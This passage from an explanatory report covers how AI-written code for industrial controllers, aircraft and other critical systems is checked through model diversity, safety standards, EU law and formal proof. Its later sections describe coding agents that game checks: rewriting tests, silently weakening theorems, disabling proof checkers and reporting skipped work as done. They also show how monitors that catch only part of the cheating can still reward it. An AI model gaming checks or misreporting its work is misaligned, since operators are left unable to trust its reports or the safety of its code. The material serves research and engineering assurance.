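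Two or more of the AI programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometry mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Programs written in different languages by different companies' models failed on exactly the same inputs.

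Voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the single-program average would have been about 173. Voting is good at overruling one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) also found a limited benefit in a larger study of 12 models and 224 programming problems, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of that expected gain. Asking a model to be more creative made almost no difference.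 Failures coincided most on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, which are the cases a safety check most needs to cover. The study used contest problems and left out the largest models.

It is unclear whether models' mistakes will become more independent as the models improve. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The Nogueira result is more relevant here because it concerns code, but it comes from far fewer models.

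Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. A reviewing model could accept the 120 °C limit for the same reason.

### Different models, analysers or people

A second model is most useful for finding disagreements. Knight and Leveson describe an Airbus A310 control system that ran two programs and disconnected itself if their outputs differed too much. A car-software team could have two models write the same function, run both versions on thousands of inputs, and ask an engineer to investigate every difference. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the code is right, because both models may have made the same mistake. A majority vote can also do worse than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*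 (2026), a vote among 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%.

A deterministic analyser gives the same result every time and isn't affected by the model's misunderstanding of a requirement, but it can only find faults that its rules describe. An agent may also act on a false warning that an engineer would ignore. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* gives the example of a server that accepts connections only from its own machine, a fault that appears only after deployment. A team can reduce both problems by reserving one analyser that the agent can't access for the final check, and by testing the running program.

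People can use knowledge that isn't in the code, such as which part of the program has already checked an address. But studies have found that code reviewers miss many flaws, and the 1986 experiment shows that people's mistakes can coincide. Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn in *Culture Clashes* that engineers may rely too much on language models or reject them without good reason. An engineer's check is more independent if they work out the expected results from the requirement before seeing the model's code or explanation.

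Planted faults can also show how independent two checks are. Suppose a company plants 100 faults, and a reviewing model misses 30 and an engineer misses 40. If their misses are unrelated, about 12 faults (30 × 40 / 100) should get past both, the same calculation Nogueira and colleagues used for failed tests. If 25 get past both, the engineer caught only five of the 30 faults the model missed, instead of the expected 18.

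## Power, water and factory control systems

Power stations and factories have independent checks in their equipment as well as their code. A chemical reactor usually has one set of controllers to hold the temperature steady and a separate safety system to shut the reactor down if those controllers fail. Both are operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Much OT runs on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that open valves, start pumps and trip circuit breakers.

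A PLC works in repeated scans, often many per second. In each scan it reads its sensors, runs its program and sets its outputs. The program also stores data between scans, such as how long a motor has been running, so the same sensor readings can produce different outputs at different times.

### Why faults in a plant are harder to fix

Faults in industrial controllers are harder to correct than faults in office software, which a company can often fix the same day. A controller may run for 20 years in a plant that stops for maintenance once a year or less, so engineers get few chances to install a correction. Switching the controller off can also be dangerous, for example if it runs the pumps that cool a reactor.

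Plants rely heavily on a separate safety system, which ideally has its own sensors, controllers and valves. Suppose the ordinary controllers let a reactor overheat once in 10 years, and the safety system fails on one in 500 of those occasions. The reactor would then explode about once in 5,000 years. But suppose one coding agent wrote the software for both systems, and the same misunderstanding affects both, disabling the shutdown on one in 20 of those occasions. The reactor would then explode about once in 200 years, even though the two systems share no equipment.

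### What nine security agencies advise

The main official advice on AI in these plants is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The advice is voluntary and has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the job, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and a safe fallback. Under the second principle, an operator should first check whether an established tool would do.

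The agencies mainly have in mind AI that runs in a plant, such as a model that predicts when a generator will need repair. They warn that AI can invent information and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

That wording doesn't rule out using a language model to write code, but writing code can involve making safety decisions. An agent makes one when it chooses a delay while programming a shutdown, as with the timeout for the aircraft spoilers, and an engineer has to approve or change that delay.

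In one sentence, CISA and its partners deal directly with AI that is "actively updating control logic". They say operators should add points where a person can intervene, using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state. This would cover an agent that can alter a controller's program while the plant is running. For AI that only makes recommendations, they suggest using the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. An engineer who installs a program drafted by an agent would presumably follow the same procedure. The agencies don't ask operators to record which model drafted a program.

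Their advice on testing AI systems also suits AI-written code. Operators should start on equipment built for testing, move on to realistic trials that include real hardware, and only then try the system in the live plant.

The agencies want operators to demand several things from suppliers:

- details of any AI in a product, including an SBOM and where the models are hosted
- a warning if the supplier finds that the AI can give bad advice or take a wrong action
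- limits on the use of plant data for training
- the ability to switch AI features off, and ideally to run the product without a constant internet connection

The last item matters for coding tools because suppliers increasingly build AI into the devices and software that engineers use to program controllers. An operator who can't switch off the AI may get AI-written code without choosing it.

Operators should also limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and be able to return any process that uses AI to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving the AI lasting access to that network, which is a strict form of least privilege. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. For AI-written code, the equivalent fallback is the previous program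 and someone who understands it.

### Safety integrity levels and tool classes in IEC 61508

The guidance sets no limits on failure rates. Those limits come from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems. It grades each safety function, such as shutting down an overheating reactor, with a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The failure limit for each level depends on how often the plant needs the function.

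| SIL | Needed once a year or less: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often or continuously: chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

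The reactor's safety system, which fails on one in 500 occasions, would meet SIL 2. The figure covers the whole function, including the sensor and the valve. For the software, the standard recommends development and testing techniques that become more demanding at each level. It doesn't require a calculated failure rate.

Testing can still provide useful evidence at the lower levels. By the rule of three, 300 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure support a claim that the program fails in fewer than one in 100 emergencies. A simulator could run those in a day. For a continuous function at SIL 3, showing that the failure rate is below even the highest allowed would take about 30 million failure-free hours, or 3,400 years.

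The standard's third part covers both the software in a safety system and the tools used to develop it (IEC, 2010). It puts these tools into three classes. T1 tools produce nothing that can end up in the running program. UL (2024), a product-testing company, gives as examples text editors and requirements or design tools that can't generate code. T2 tools, such as static analysers, can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools can produce output that becomes part of the running program, according to AdaCore, which sells programming tools. The usual example is a compiler.

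An AI that writes controller code belongs in T3, and one that only writes tests or reviews code belongs in T2. Going by UL's examples, a language model that only drafts requirements might count as T1, the class that gets the least scrutiny. That seems too lenient, since a wrong temperature limit in a requirement is likely to end up in the code.

For both T2 and T3 tools, the standard requires documentation of how the tool behaves, and the developer must assess how its faults could affect the program. T3 tools also need evidence, from successful past use and from tests, that they behave as documented. A compiler can meet this requirement because the programming language's definition specifies what each statement must do. Nothing comparable defines the correct output of a language model for a request in English.

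Without that evidence, the developer has to control the effects of the tool's faults another way, such as by checking its output. A team can therefore use a coding agent for a safety function, but it has to assume that every program the agent writes may contain any kind of fault. Aviation's rules lead to much the same result, including the need to reassess a qualified tool whenever it changes.

The three classes apply only to off-line tools, which can't affect the safety system while it is running. IEC 61508 treats a tool that can as part of the safety system, so an agent with permission to change a running safety controller would have to meet the standard's requirements for safety software. Those requirements are far stricter than the agencies' advice to add points where a person can intervene.

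### How well models write controller code

Engineers program PLCs in the languages of another standard, IEC 61131-3. One of these languages, Structured Text, resembles ordinary program code. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 301 Structured Text tasks. They ran each program the models wrote beside a hidden reference program and compared the outputs after every scan.

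When the models simply received the requirement and the list of inputs and outputs, 84.9% of their programs compiled and 74.6% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did best, with 96.7% and 84.4%. Across this method and three more elaborate ones from earlier research, which Chen and colleagues had to adapt, the averages were 84.0% and 72.1%. Results fell sharply as programs got longer:

| Length of the reference program | Compiled | Behaved correctly |
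|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 lines | 90.8% | 87.2% |
| 21–40 lines | 88.6% | 80.4% |
| 41–80 lines | 72.9% | 54.6% |
| More than 80 lines | 72.7% | 48.6% |

The group with the longest programs had only 27 tasks, and the longest reference program had 170 lines. The program for a whole plant can be far longer.

In one case, GPT-4o wrote a faulty shift register, a program that moves a row of values along by one place at each step. A bottling line might use one to remember which of the last four bottles failed inspection. The program updated the first place before copying the old values along, so the newest value spread to all four places at once. On the bottling line, one good bottle would have erased the marks for the three before it. In the test, a later reset corrected the outputs, so anyone who checked only the final outputs would have missed the fault.

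Such temporary errors are common. Chen and colleagues studied 157 programs, written by five of the models, that compiled and ran but gave wrong outputs. Checking only the final scan would have missed 98 of them, and checking every fifth scan would have missed 34. In a plant, a valve that opens at the wrong moment can cause damage before the next check. The most common faults were in how programs updated their outputs, in arithmetic and limits, and in timing.

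The researchers also built a method that generates five programs, repairs those that don't compile, and picks one using tests that the same model wrote beforehand. It raised the share of correct programs from 74.6% to 83.3%. About one in nine programs still compiled but failed. Writing the tests first doesn't prevent a misreading that affects both the tests and the code.

These percentages can't be compared with a SIL, because they count faulty programs and a SIL limits how often one safety function fails. A pass is also fairly weak evidence, since a typical task had one scenario of 15 scans. But the study doesn't include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

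*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding check, in which a separate tool tried to prove that each finished program had the properties its task required. The researchers, from the Chinese appliance maker Midea and the German industrial robot maker KUKA, built a system that lets a model write controller code, then compiles it, runs it and sends it back for repair. On 117 tasks, an average of 72.6% of programs passed this check across seven models, compared with 63.9% for the best earlier method.

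A program passed if the checker confirmed at least 80% of its properties. A program with ten required properties could therefore pass while violating two, such as a requirement that two valves never open together. The 80% rule comes from the earlier benchmark that supplied the tasks. PLC engineers who audited that benchmark found defects in the answer keys for 43 of the 117 tasks.

Tu and colleagues also set 65 tasks in which the new code had to work inside an existing project, which is closer to an engineer's job. Their system scored 52.2 out of 100 for matching the outputs of a reference program, compared with 31.4 for the best earlier method. Much of the benefit came from checking, and with one model the score rose from 23.1 to 54.1 as the researchers added checks.

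Two features of the system would be useful to any plant. Every edit cancels all earlier test results, so an agent can't pass the tests, change the code and keep the results. The system also compares the hash of the delivered file with that of the file it compiled. Even so, an adapted version that Chen and colleagues ran with GPT-4o accepted 75 programs, six of which failed the team's scan-by-scan comparison.

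KUKA has built the system into its programming software. Development time reportedly fell by an average of 45% in internal projects there, though this figure comes from the company that makes the product. As in aviation, checking safety functions could take up much of the time saved.

### What EU law adds

Two EU laws might seem to cover AI-written controller code. The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act is a system that monitors water pressure. Makers of such systems will have to manage risks, keep logs and technical documents, and allow for human oversight. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

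A pump program written by an AI probably falls outside this category. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, whereas a program that compares a temperature with 80 °C follows a fixed rule. This is slightly arguable, because the Act's introductory text excludes systems whose rules come solely from people, and here a model wrote the rule. But the finished program is identical to one a person might have written, so it would be odd to regulate it differently. The coding model is an AI system, but its purpose is to write code rather than to protect the water supply.

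The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements that connect to a device or network, which includes most modern controllers and their software. It applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code. From December 11, 2027, a manufacturer must assess a product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and keep an SBOM. It must also provide security updates for as long as customers can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products.

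A company that sells a controller with AI-written software is therefore responsible for its security flaws. But the Act deals with security, so a wrong alarm limit that no attacker can exploit wouldn't normally breach it. The Act also applies only to products that someone puts on the market. If a water utility's own engineer uses an agent to change the utility's pump program, neither Act is likely to apply to the new code. The utility would still have duties under other laws, including the EU's NIS2 directive, which requires operators of essential services to manage their cybersecurity risks.

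Products on the market before December 2027 are exempt from most of the Cyber Resilience Act unless someone substantially modifies them. Controllers can last 20 years, so plants could still be running exempt equipment in the 2040s.

### The risk of moving too fast and the risk of waiting

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a December paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can make it safe. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. The paper proposes that federal and state governments and companies now apply to AI the practices that reduced the risks of earlier technologies in critical systems. The authors expect that changing course later will be very expensive and that fewer people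 will be able to step in when something goes wrong.

Pendleton and colleagues mainly discuss AI that helps run infrastructure, but their point about timing applies at least as well to AI-written code. A controller program that an agent writes in 2026 could still be running in 2046, long after the vendor has withdrawn the model. If the operator keeps no specification or tests, engineers will have to work out what the program does from the code alone. Robert Lee (2026) raises a related concern in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warning that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its own control systems. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial security company that sells this kind of monitoring.

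The opposing worry is that caution leaves old, vulnerable equipment in place. Krejsa (2025), in *Securing America's Energy Infrastructure*, told a congressional subcommittee that Chinese hackers had already got into the ageing US power grid, and sees the construction needed to power AI data centres as a chance to build a more secure one. Montgomery (2026), in testimony to another subcommittee, blamed persistent under-investment in defence and resilience. In its November 2026 report *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, the OT Cyber Coalition warns that attackers are using AI to find flaws and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. The coalition is an industry group, and one of its aims is to get AI-based defences into plants.

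Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies made a similar case in an open letter, which called for infrastructure operators to get advanced AI and for dangerous flaws to be fixed faster. The AI companies would presumably gain customers as a result. According to IANS Research's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), the letter contained no financial commitments.

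This is a good argument for replacing and repairing old equipment, but a weaker one for relaxing the checks on AI-written code. Suppose a plant can install patches only during its yearly shutdown. If writing and testing a patch takes four weeks, a newly discovered flaw will stay open for about seven months on average, including six months of waiting for the next shutdown. If an agent cuts the four weeks to one day, the flaw will still stay open for about six months on average. The plant would gain more from a spare controller that lets engineers install patches without stopping the process.

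In the meantime, agents can search old programs for flaws, write the missing documentation, and draft patches for engineers to try on a test controller, all without access to the live plant. Small utilities may lack the money for a test controller or the staff to use it. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends that Congress fund security work at infrastructure operators, including local utilities.

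## Proving AI-written code correct

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tried, so an engineer who may not be able to correct a controller for years would like more than a clean test record. Formal verification is mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets its specification for every input. It also removes the need to trust the author, because a proof checker, which can be quite a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a model's invented steps can waste time but can't get a false proof accepted as long as the checker works. Even if the checker rejects 999 of a model's proofs, one that it accepts gives as much assurance as an expert's.

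### A proof for a three-line program

Suppose a coding agent writes a function that keeps a pump's speed between two limits:

```
clamp(x, low, high):
    if x < low:  return low
    if x > high: return high
    return x
```

The specification assumes that low is no greater than high. It requires the function to return the permitted speed, from low to high inclusive, that is closest to the requested speed, x. The proof has three cases, which together cover every number. If x is below low, the function returns low, which is permitted, and every other permitted speed is further from x. If x is above high, the function returns high, and the same argument applies. Otherwise x is permitted and the function returns it, so no other speed can be closer.

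Suppose the specification requires only that the result lie between the limits. A function that ignores x and always returns low also satisfies it, and the checker will accept the proof. With limits of 20% and 80%, the pump would run at 20% whatever the request. The engineer could also require the function to return any permitted request unchanged, but a request for 95% could still produce 20%. One ordinary test would expose either fault, so proved code is still worth testing.

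### What proofs cost when people wrote them

Two projects from the 2000s showed that people could prove real software correct, with great effort. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code (here, C) into processor instructions. Its proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The proof of seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart), took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts that at 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C.

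Both projects left something outside the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts that researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found bugs in its unproved front end but none in the proved parts that optimise code. An attacker may be able to learn secrets from how long operations take in seL4, and researchers are still extending the proofs to prevent this. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison (2026) says that protection against timing leaks is provable only if the processor provides certain features, and also describes a gap between the kernel's proof and the programs that run on it.

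### FORGE, from requirements to restricted Java

Most companies don't write critical software in the languages that proof tools handle best. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore built FORGE, a system in which an AI model writes Java code, and conventional programs extract mathematical models from that code. The developer never has to read the mathematical models.

Engineers first write numbered requirements. For example, SRanger, a small ground robot and one of the three test cases, must drive forward, turn when an obstacle is too close, and stop on command. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the Java in five stages, from the overall structure to the controller and a final self-review, and a developer reviews each stage before the next begins.

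The model may use only a restricted form of Java. The controller must be a single function that first checks which mode the robot is in, such as moving or turning, and then goes through that mode's transitions in order of priority. FORGE forbids several features of modern Java because its extraction program can't translate them. Before extraction, FORGE checks that the code compiles, follows these rules, and has links to and from every requirement.

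FORGE then converts the Java into a state machine, a map of the modes and the events that move the robot between them. Three tools check the result:

- Dafny checks each transition against a contract, for example that the robot ends up in the turning mode when the condition for turning is true. This can fail if a transition with higher priority sends the robot elsewhere.
- FDR4 explores the behaviour of the whole state machine.
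- Isabelle proves that every mode has an available operation and that certain facts about the stored data always hold.

If a check fails, FORGE translates the failure into an instruction about the Java, and the model tries again.

FDR4 is a refinement checker. Process A refines process B if B can also do everything A can do and refuse every event A can refuse. An engineer can write the permitted behaviour as one process and use FDR4 to check whether the controller refines it. If it doesn't, FDR4 returns a sequence of events that leads to the violation.

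In FORGE's experiments, FDR4 established only two general properties. The controller never reaches a state in which it refuses every event (deadlock) and never enters an endless series of internal steps (divergence). A robot that turned towards every obstacle could have both properties. The researchers also had to limit some variables to 0 and 1 to make the search finite.

### FORGE's results and what they leave out

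The researchers ran FORGE on three published designs:

| | SRanger | Last Response Engine | Chemical Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Drives a small ground robot | Keeps an underwater vehicle from colliding | Drives a robot that looks for a gas leak |
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Passed every check on the first attempt, with no feedback | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
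| Passed with feedback from compilation and extraction only | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Passed with full feedback | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Attempts needed with full feedback | 2 | 2–3 | 2–3 |

The improvement clearly came from the proof tools' feedback, but the first-attempt figures are a poor guide to how dangerous the drafts were. All ten SRanger drafts clashed with a reserved word, "clock", and none of the ten Chemical Detector drafts compiled. In another case, Isabelle rejected the Chemical Detector because its final mode had nothing left to do. Wei and colleagues call that behaviour benign, but the model still had to add an idle step to complete the proof.

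A more serious weakness is that FORGE generates the Dafny contracts from the Java, not directly from the requirements. If the model wrote Java that made the robot turn at 5 cm instead of 50 cm, the contract would presumably contain the same mistake and the proof would succeed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their check of the links between requirements and code finds missing implementations but not incorrect ones.

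The FORGE paper describes the tool's output as evidence towards an assurance case, not certification. Certification would also need evidence about the development process, validated requirements, independent checks, version control, a review of the assurance case and qualified tools. The paper doesn't show that the extracted model always means the same as the Java code, so an aircraft maker couldn't use a pass from FORGE to skip a check that DO-178C requires. All three designs are robot controllers of a kind that suits FORGE's extraction, and Claude wrote all the code.

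### From single functions to a whole operating system

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) tested how often nine models could write code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested the models on those that passed quality checks. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a proof tool for the language Rust) and 27% in Lean (a programming language with its own proof checker). The best single model in each language succeeded on 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9% respectively. Most solutions were shorter than 100 lines. In a hand-checked sample of successes, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals.

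*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with newer models. It turned 43 real software projects into Lean tasks with 2,705 specifications. GPT-5.5 did best, proving 87.3% of the specifications, but it completed only 27 projects within the 90-minute limit. The unproved specifications matter because the code may violate them. Agents mostly failed on properties that depended on many parts of a program, and there were ten projects that no model completed.

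With more time and expert guidance, AI has helped to verify a whole operating system. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code to prove properties of the 6,657-line kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, and of several programs that run on it. The proof is about 1.6 million lines long, though nobody has to read it, and took 102 days, including the time to build the method. CertiKOS, a kernel of similar size from before AI could help, needed nearly 200,000 lines of proof, according to *PROMISE* (2026).

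The work found 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It still depended on experts, who designed the overall plan, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications, and wrote prompts about three times as long as their paper. xv6 is also much simpler than the operating system of a bank's server.

The main theorem covers what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the computer can print only "hello world" or one of a list of errors. A computer that never printed anything would also satisfy the theorem, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that it is easy to run xv6 and see that it does print. They haven't yet proved that every program keeps making progress, or that one program can't leak data to another.

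Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers far more software but proves less about it. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned existing fuzz tests into specifications and proved that no input up to 64 MB would cause a memory error, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, and the work found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. A library could still pass if it produced wrong results without causing a memory error. For one program, the Linux kernel's zlib compression code, Claude also proved that the code follows its published standard.

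### What stays outside the proof

A proof of the pump function would still leave several ways for the pump to fail:

| Outside the proof | What could go wrong | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The limit is 80%, but this pump overheats above 70% | Validation by an engineer who knows the pump |
| Hardware | A faulty memory chip changes the stored limit | Spare hardware and a separate shutdown system |
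| Timing | The right speed arrives two seconds late | Timing analysis and measurements on the real controller |
| Compiler | The compiler mistranslates a comparison | A proved compiler, or a proof about the compiled program |
| Surrounding code | Another function passes the limits in the wrong order | A proof that every caller meets the assumption |

Kaashoek and Zeldovich, like Anthropic, proved properties of the compiled program so that they did not have to trust a compiler. They still had to trust a mathematical description of the processor, and they found a bug in the official one they used. A proof can also be correct for ordinary numbers but not cover special values. A failed sensor may produce a value meaning "not a number", for which both of the pump function's comparisons are false, so the function would return that value as the speed.

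Requiring proof can make a program's timing worse. In five cases in Vero, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to prove with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specification. The lost efficiency might be harmless in an office program, but it could make a controller miss its deadline.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* shows how much it matters which code a proof covers. The researcher had Claude run more than 105 million fuzz tests on lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the program's own code. They did find one in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program needs, and a crash in lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had proved correct. A 156-byte file labelled as containing an enormous amount of data could trigger the crash.

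### Testing the specification

Specifications contain mistakes just as programs do, so they need testing too. An engineer can start by checking a useless program against the specification, such as a function that always returns the lower limit. If the checker accepts it, the specification is too weak. The engineer can also test for weakness by planting faults in a correct program, since the proof should then fail for each fault that matters.

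Some of this checking can be automatic. FORGE rejects proofs in which the requirement is just "true", which every program satisfies. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) proposes checking that the guarantees proved for a program refer to something defined in the separate specification. But this check will pass a definition with a sensible name, such as "safe speed", even if every number satisfies it.

A specification can also contradict itself. If it assumes that the lower limit is both above and below the upper one, no input meets the assumption, so every program passes. If it instead requires the result to be both above and below 50%, no program can pass. In Vero, an agent that suspects a specification is impossible to meet can submit a proof that it is. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, but Ye and colleagues warn that a specification that can be met may still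 be wrong or incomplete.

None of these methods finds a requirement that nobody wrote down. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The result passed the tests, and it would also have been provably correct under a specification that covered only the format and speed of replies. Running the specification on realistic examples gives people a chance to notice a missing requirement.

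The risk is greater when one model writes both the specification and the proof. If it misreads 80% as 90%, the code and specification will both use the wrong figure and the proof will still succeed. Experiments with car software suggest that a second model may make the same mistake. Models also sometimes weaken a theorem without saying so to make it easier to prove, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*. Bursuc and colleagues had to block attempts to switch off the proof checker or replace a requirement with "true". Training that rewards accepted proofs could encourage such tricks.

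A team can prevent the crudest tricks by locking the specification before the model starts. Vero's grader copies only the agent's permitted edits into a fresh version of the project and rejects proofs that rely on unapproved assumptions. If a model drafts the specification, an engineer should approve it before seeing the code, and any later change should need new approval.

### Whether proof will become routine

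Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, and proofs have since become faster to write, which supports the prediction. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in roughly 96 hours, when a comparable proof had taken its author several months by hand. Amazon's cloud business uses a formally verified program that adds random noise to data to protect privacy, according to Lean (2026), and Microsoft's cryptography library is being verified as engineers write it. David Hardin of Collins Aerospace told the seL4 Summit (2026) that the question is increasingly why you wouldn't use formal verification.

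Proof could also relieve the shortage of reviewers. A proof checker can examine a million lines overnight with no loss of accuracy, so people could spend their time on the specification, which may be much shorter than the code. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) draws on one person's work with a group of AI agents to argue that proof now saves effort, because it makes large amounts of AI output usable. Lorica adds that an agent can safely try many ways to speed up a program if each version must still pass the proof check.

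The opposing argument is that writing the proof was only part of the problem. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have little reason to understate what proof can do. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

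Many requirements are hard to state precisely. A water utility wants alarms that warn staff in good time but don't sound so often that staff ignore them, and no formula fully captures that. FORGE's three controllers needed 155 written requirements for 1,452 lines of Java, about one for every nine lines, and Wei and colleagues call writing them a considerable effort. Someone also has to decide details the requirements leave open, such as the half-second timeout for the aircraft spoilers. The Boeing 737 MAX software met its specification, so proving that it did would not have made the aircraft safe.

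A team doesn't need a complete specification to benefit from proof. It can prove that two valves are never open at the same time, that a ledger's debits equal its credits, or that an order router never sends more shares than the customer ordered. Engineers can state each of these properties in a line or two, and a violation could be disastrous. Well before proof covers whole products, it seems likely to become routine for such properties and for software with an exact published standard, such as compression and cryptography.

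A proof that code is correct helps only if the operator runs that code. A proof of Knight Capital's new router code would not have helped on the eighth server, which was running the old code.

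## How these requirements bear on model development

Reviews, tests and proofs check code after a model has written it. AI developers can act earlier, through how they train a model, what they measure before releasing it and how long they keep it available. They make a few of these changes in response to customers or regulators. They make most of them for other reasons, such as making training more stable or preventing a repeat of an incident, and these help operators only as a side effect.

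### How tests can teach a model to cheat

Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, an automatic scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what earned the highest rewards. Tests are convenient scorers because a computer can run them on thousands of programs without human help.

A program can pass its tests without working correctly. Suppose a task asks for a pump alarm at 80 °C, and the tests try 75, 81 and 95 °C. A program that only stores the right answers for those three readings, or one that rewrites the tests, gets the same reward as a working alarm. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described an early case in 2016, in which a boat in a racing game kept circling to collect points and never finished the race.

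Coding agents cheat in similar ways. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. NIST found agents that passed coding tests by looking up later versions of the project's code. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models chances to skip verification steps or tamper with the functions that scored their work. Skipped checks are a particular problem for operators because the agent may still report that the job is done.

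*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) explains why training can still reward cheating when a monitor deducts points for the cheating it detects. Suppose passing the tests earns one point, and a model can pass a hard task 40% of the time by working honestly or 95% of the time by cheating. The monitor detects 30% of attempts to cheat and deducts one point for each. Honest work then earns 0.40 points on average, while cheating earns 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. The monitor would have to detect more than 55% of the cheating for honest work to score higher.

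Those figures are invented. The detection rate can also fall during training, because cheating that escapes the monitor keeps its full reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. This prevented even some cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, though they tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

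Telling a trained model not to cheat helps, but not enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions against cheating cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four models cheat more. Without such instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

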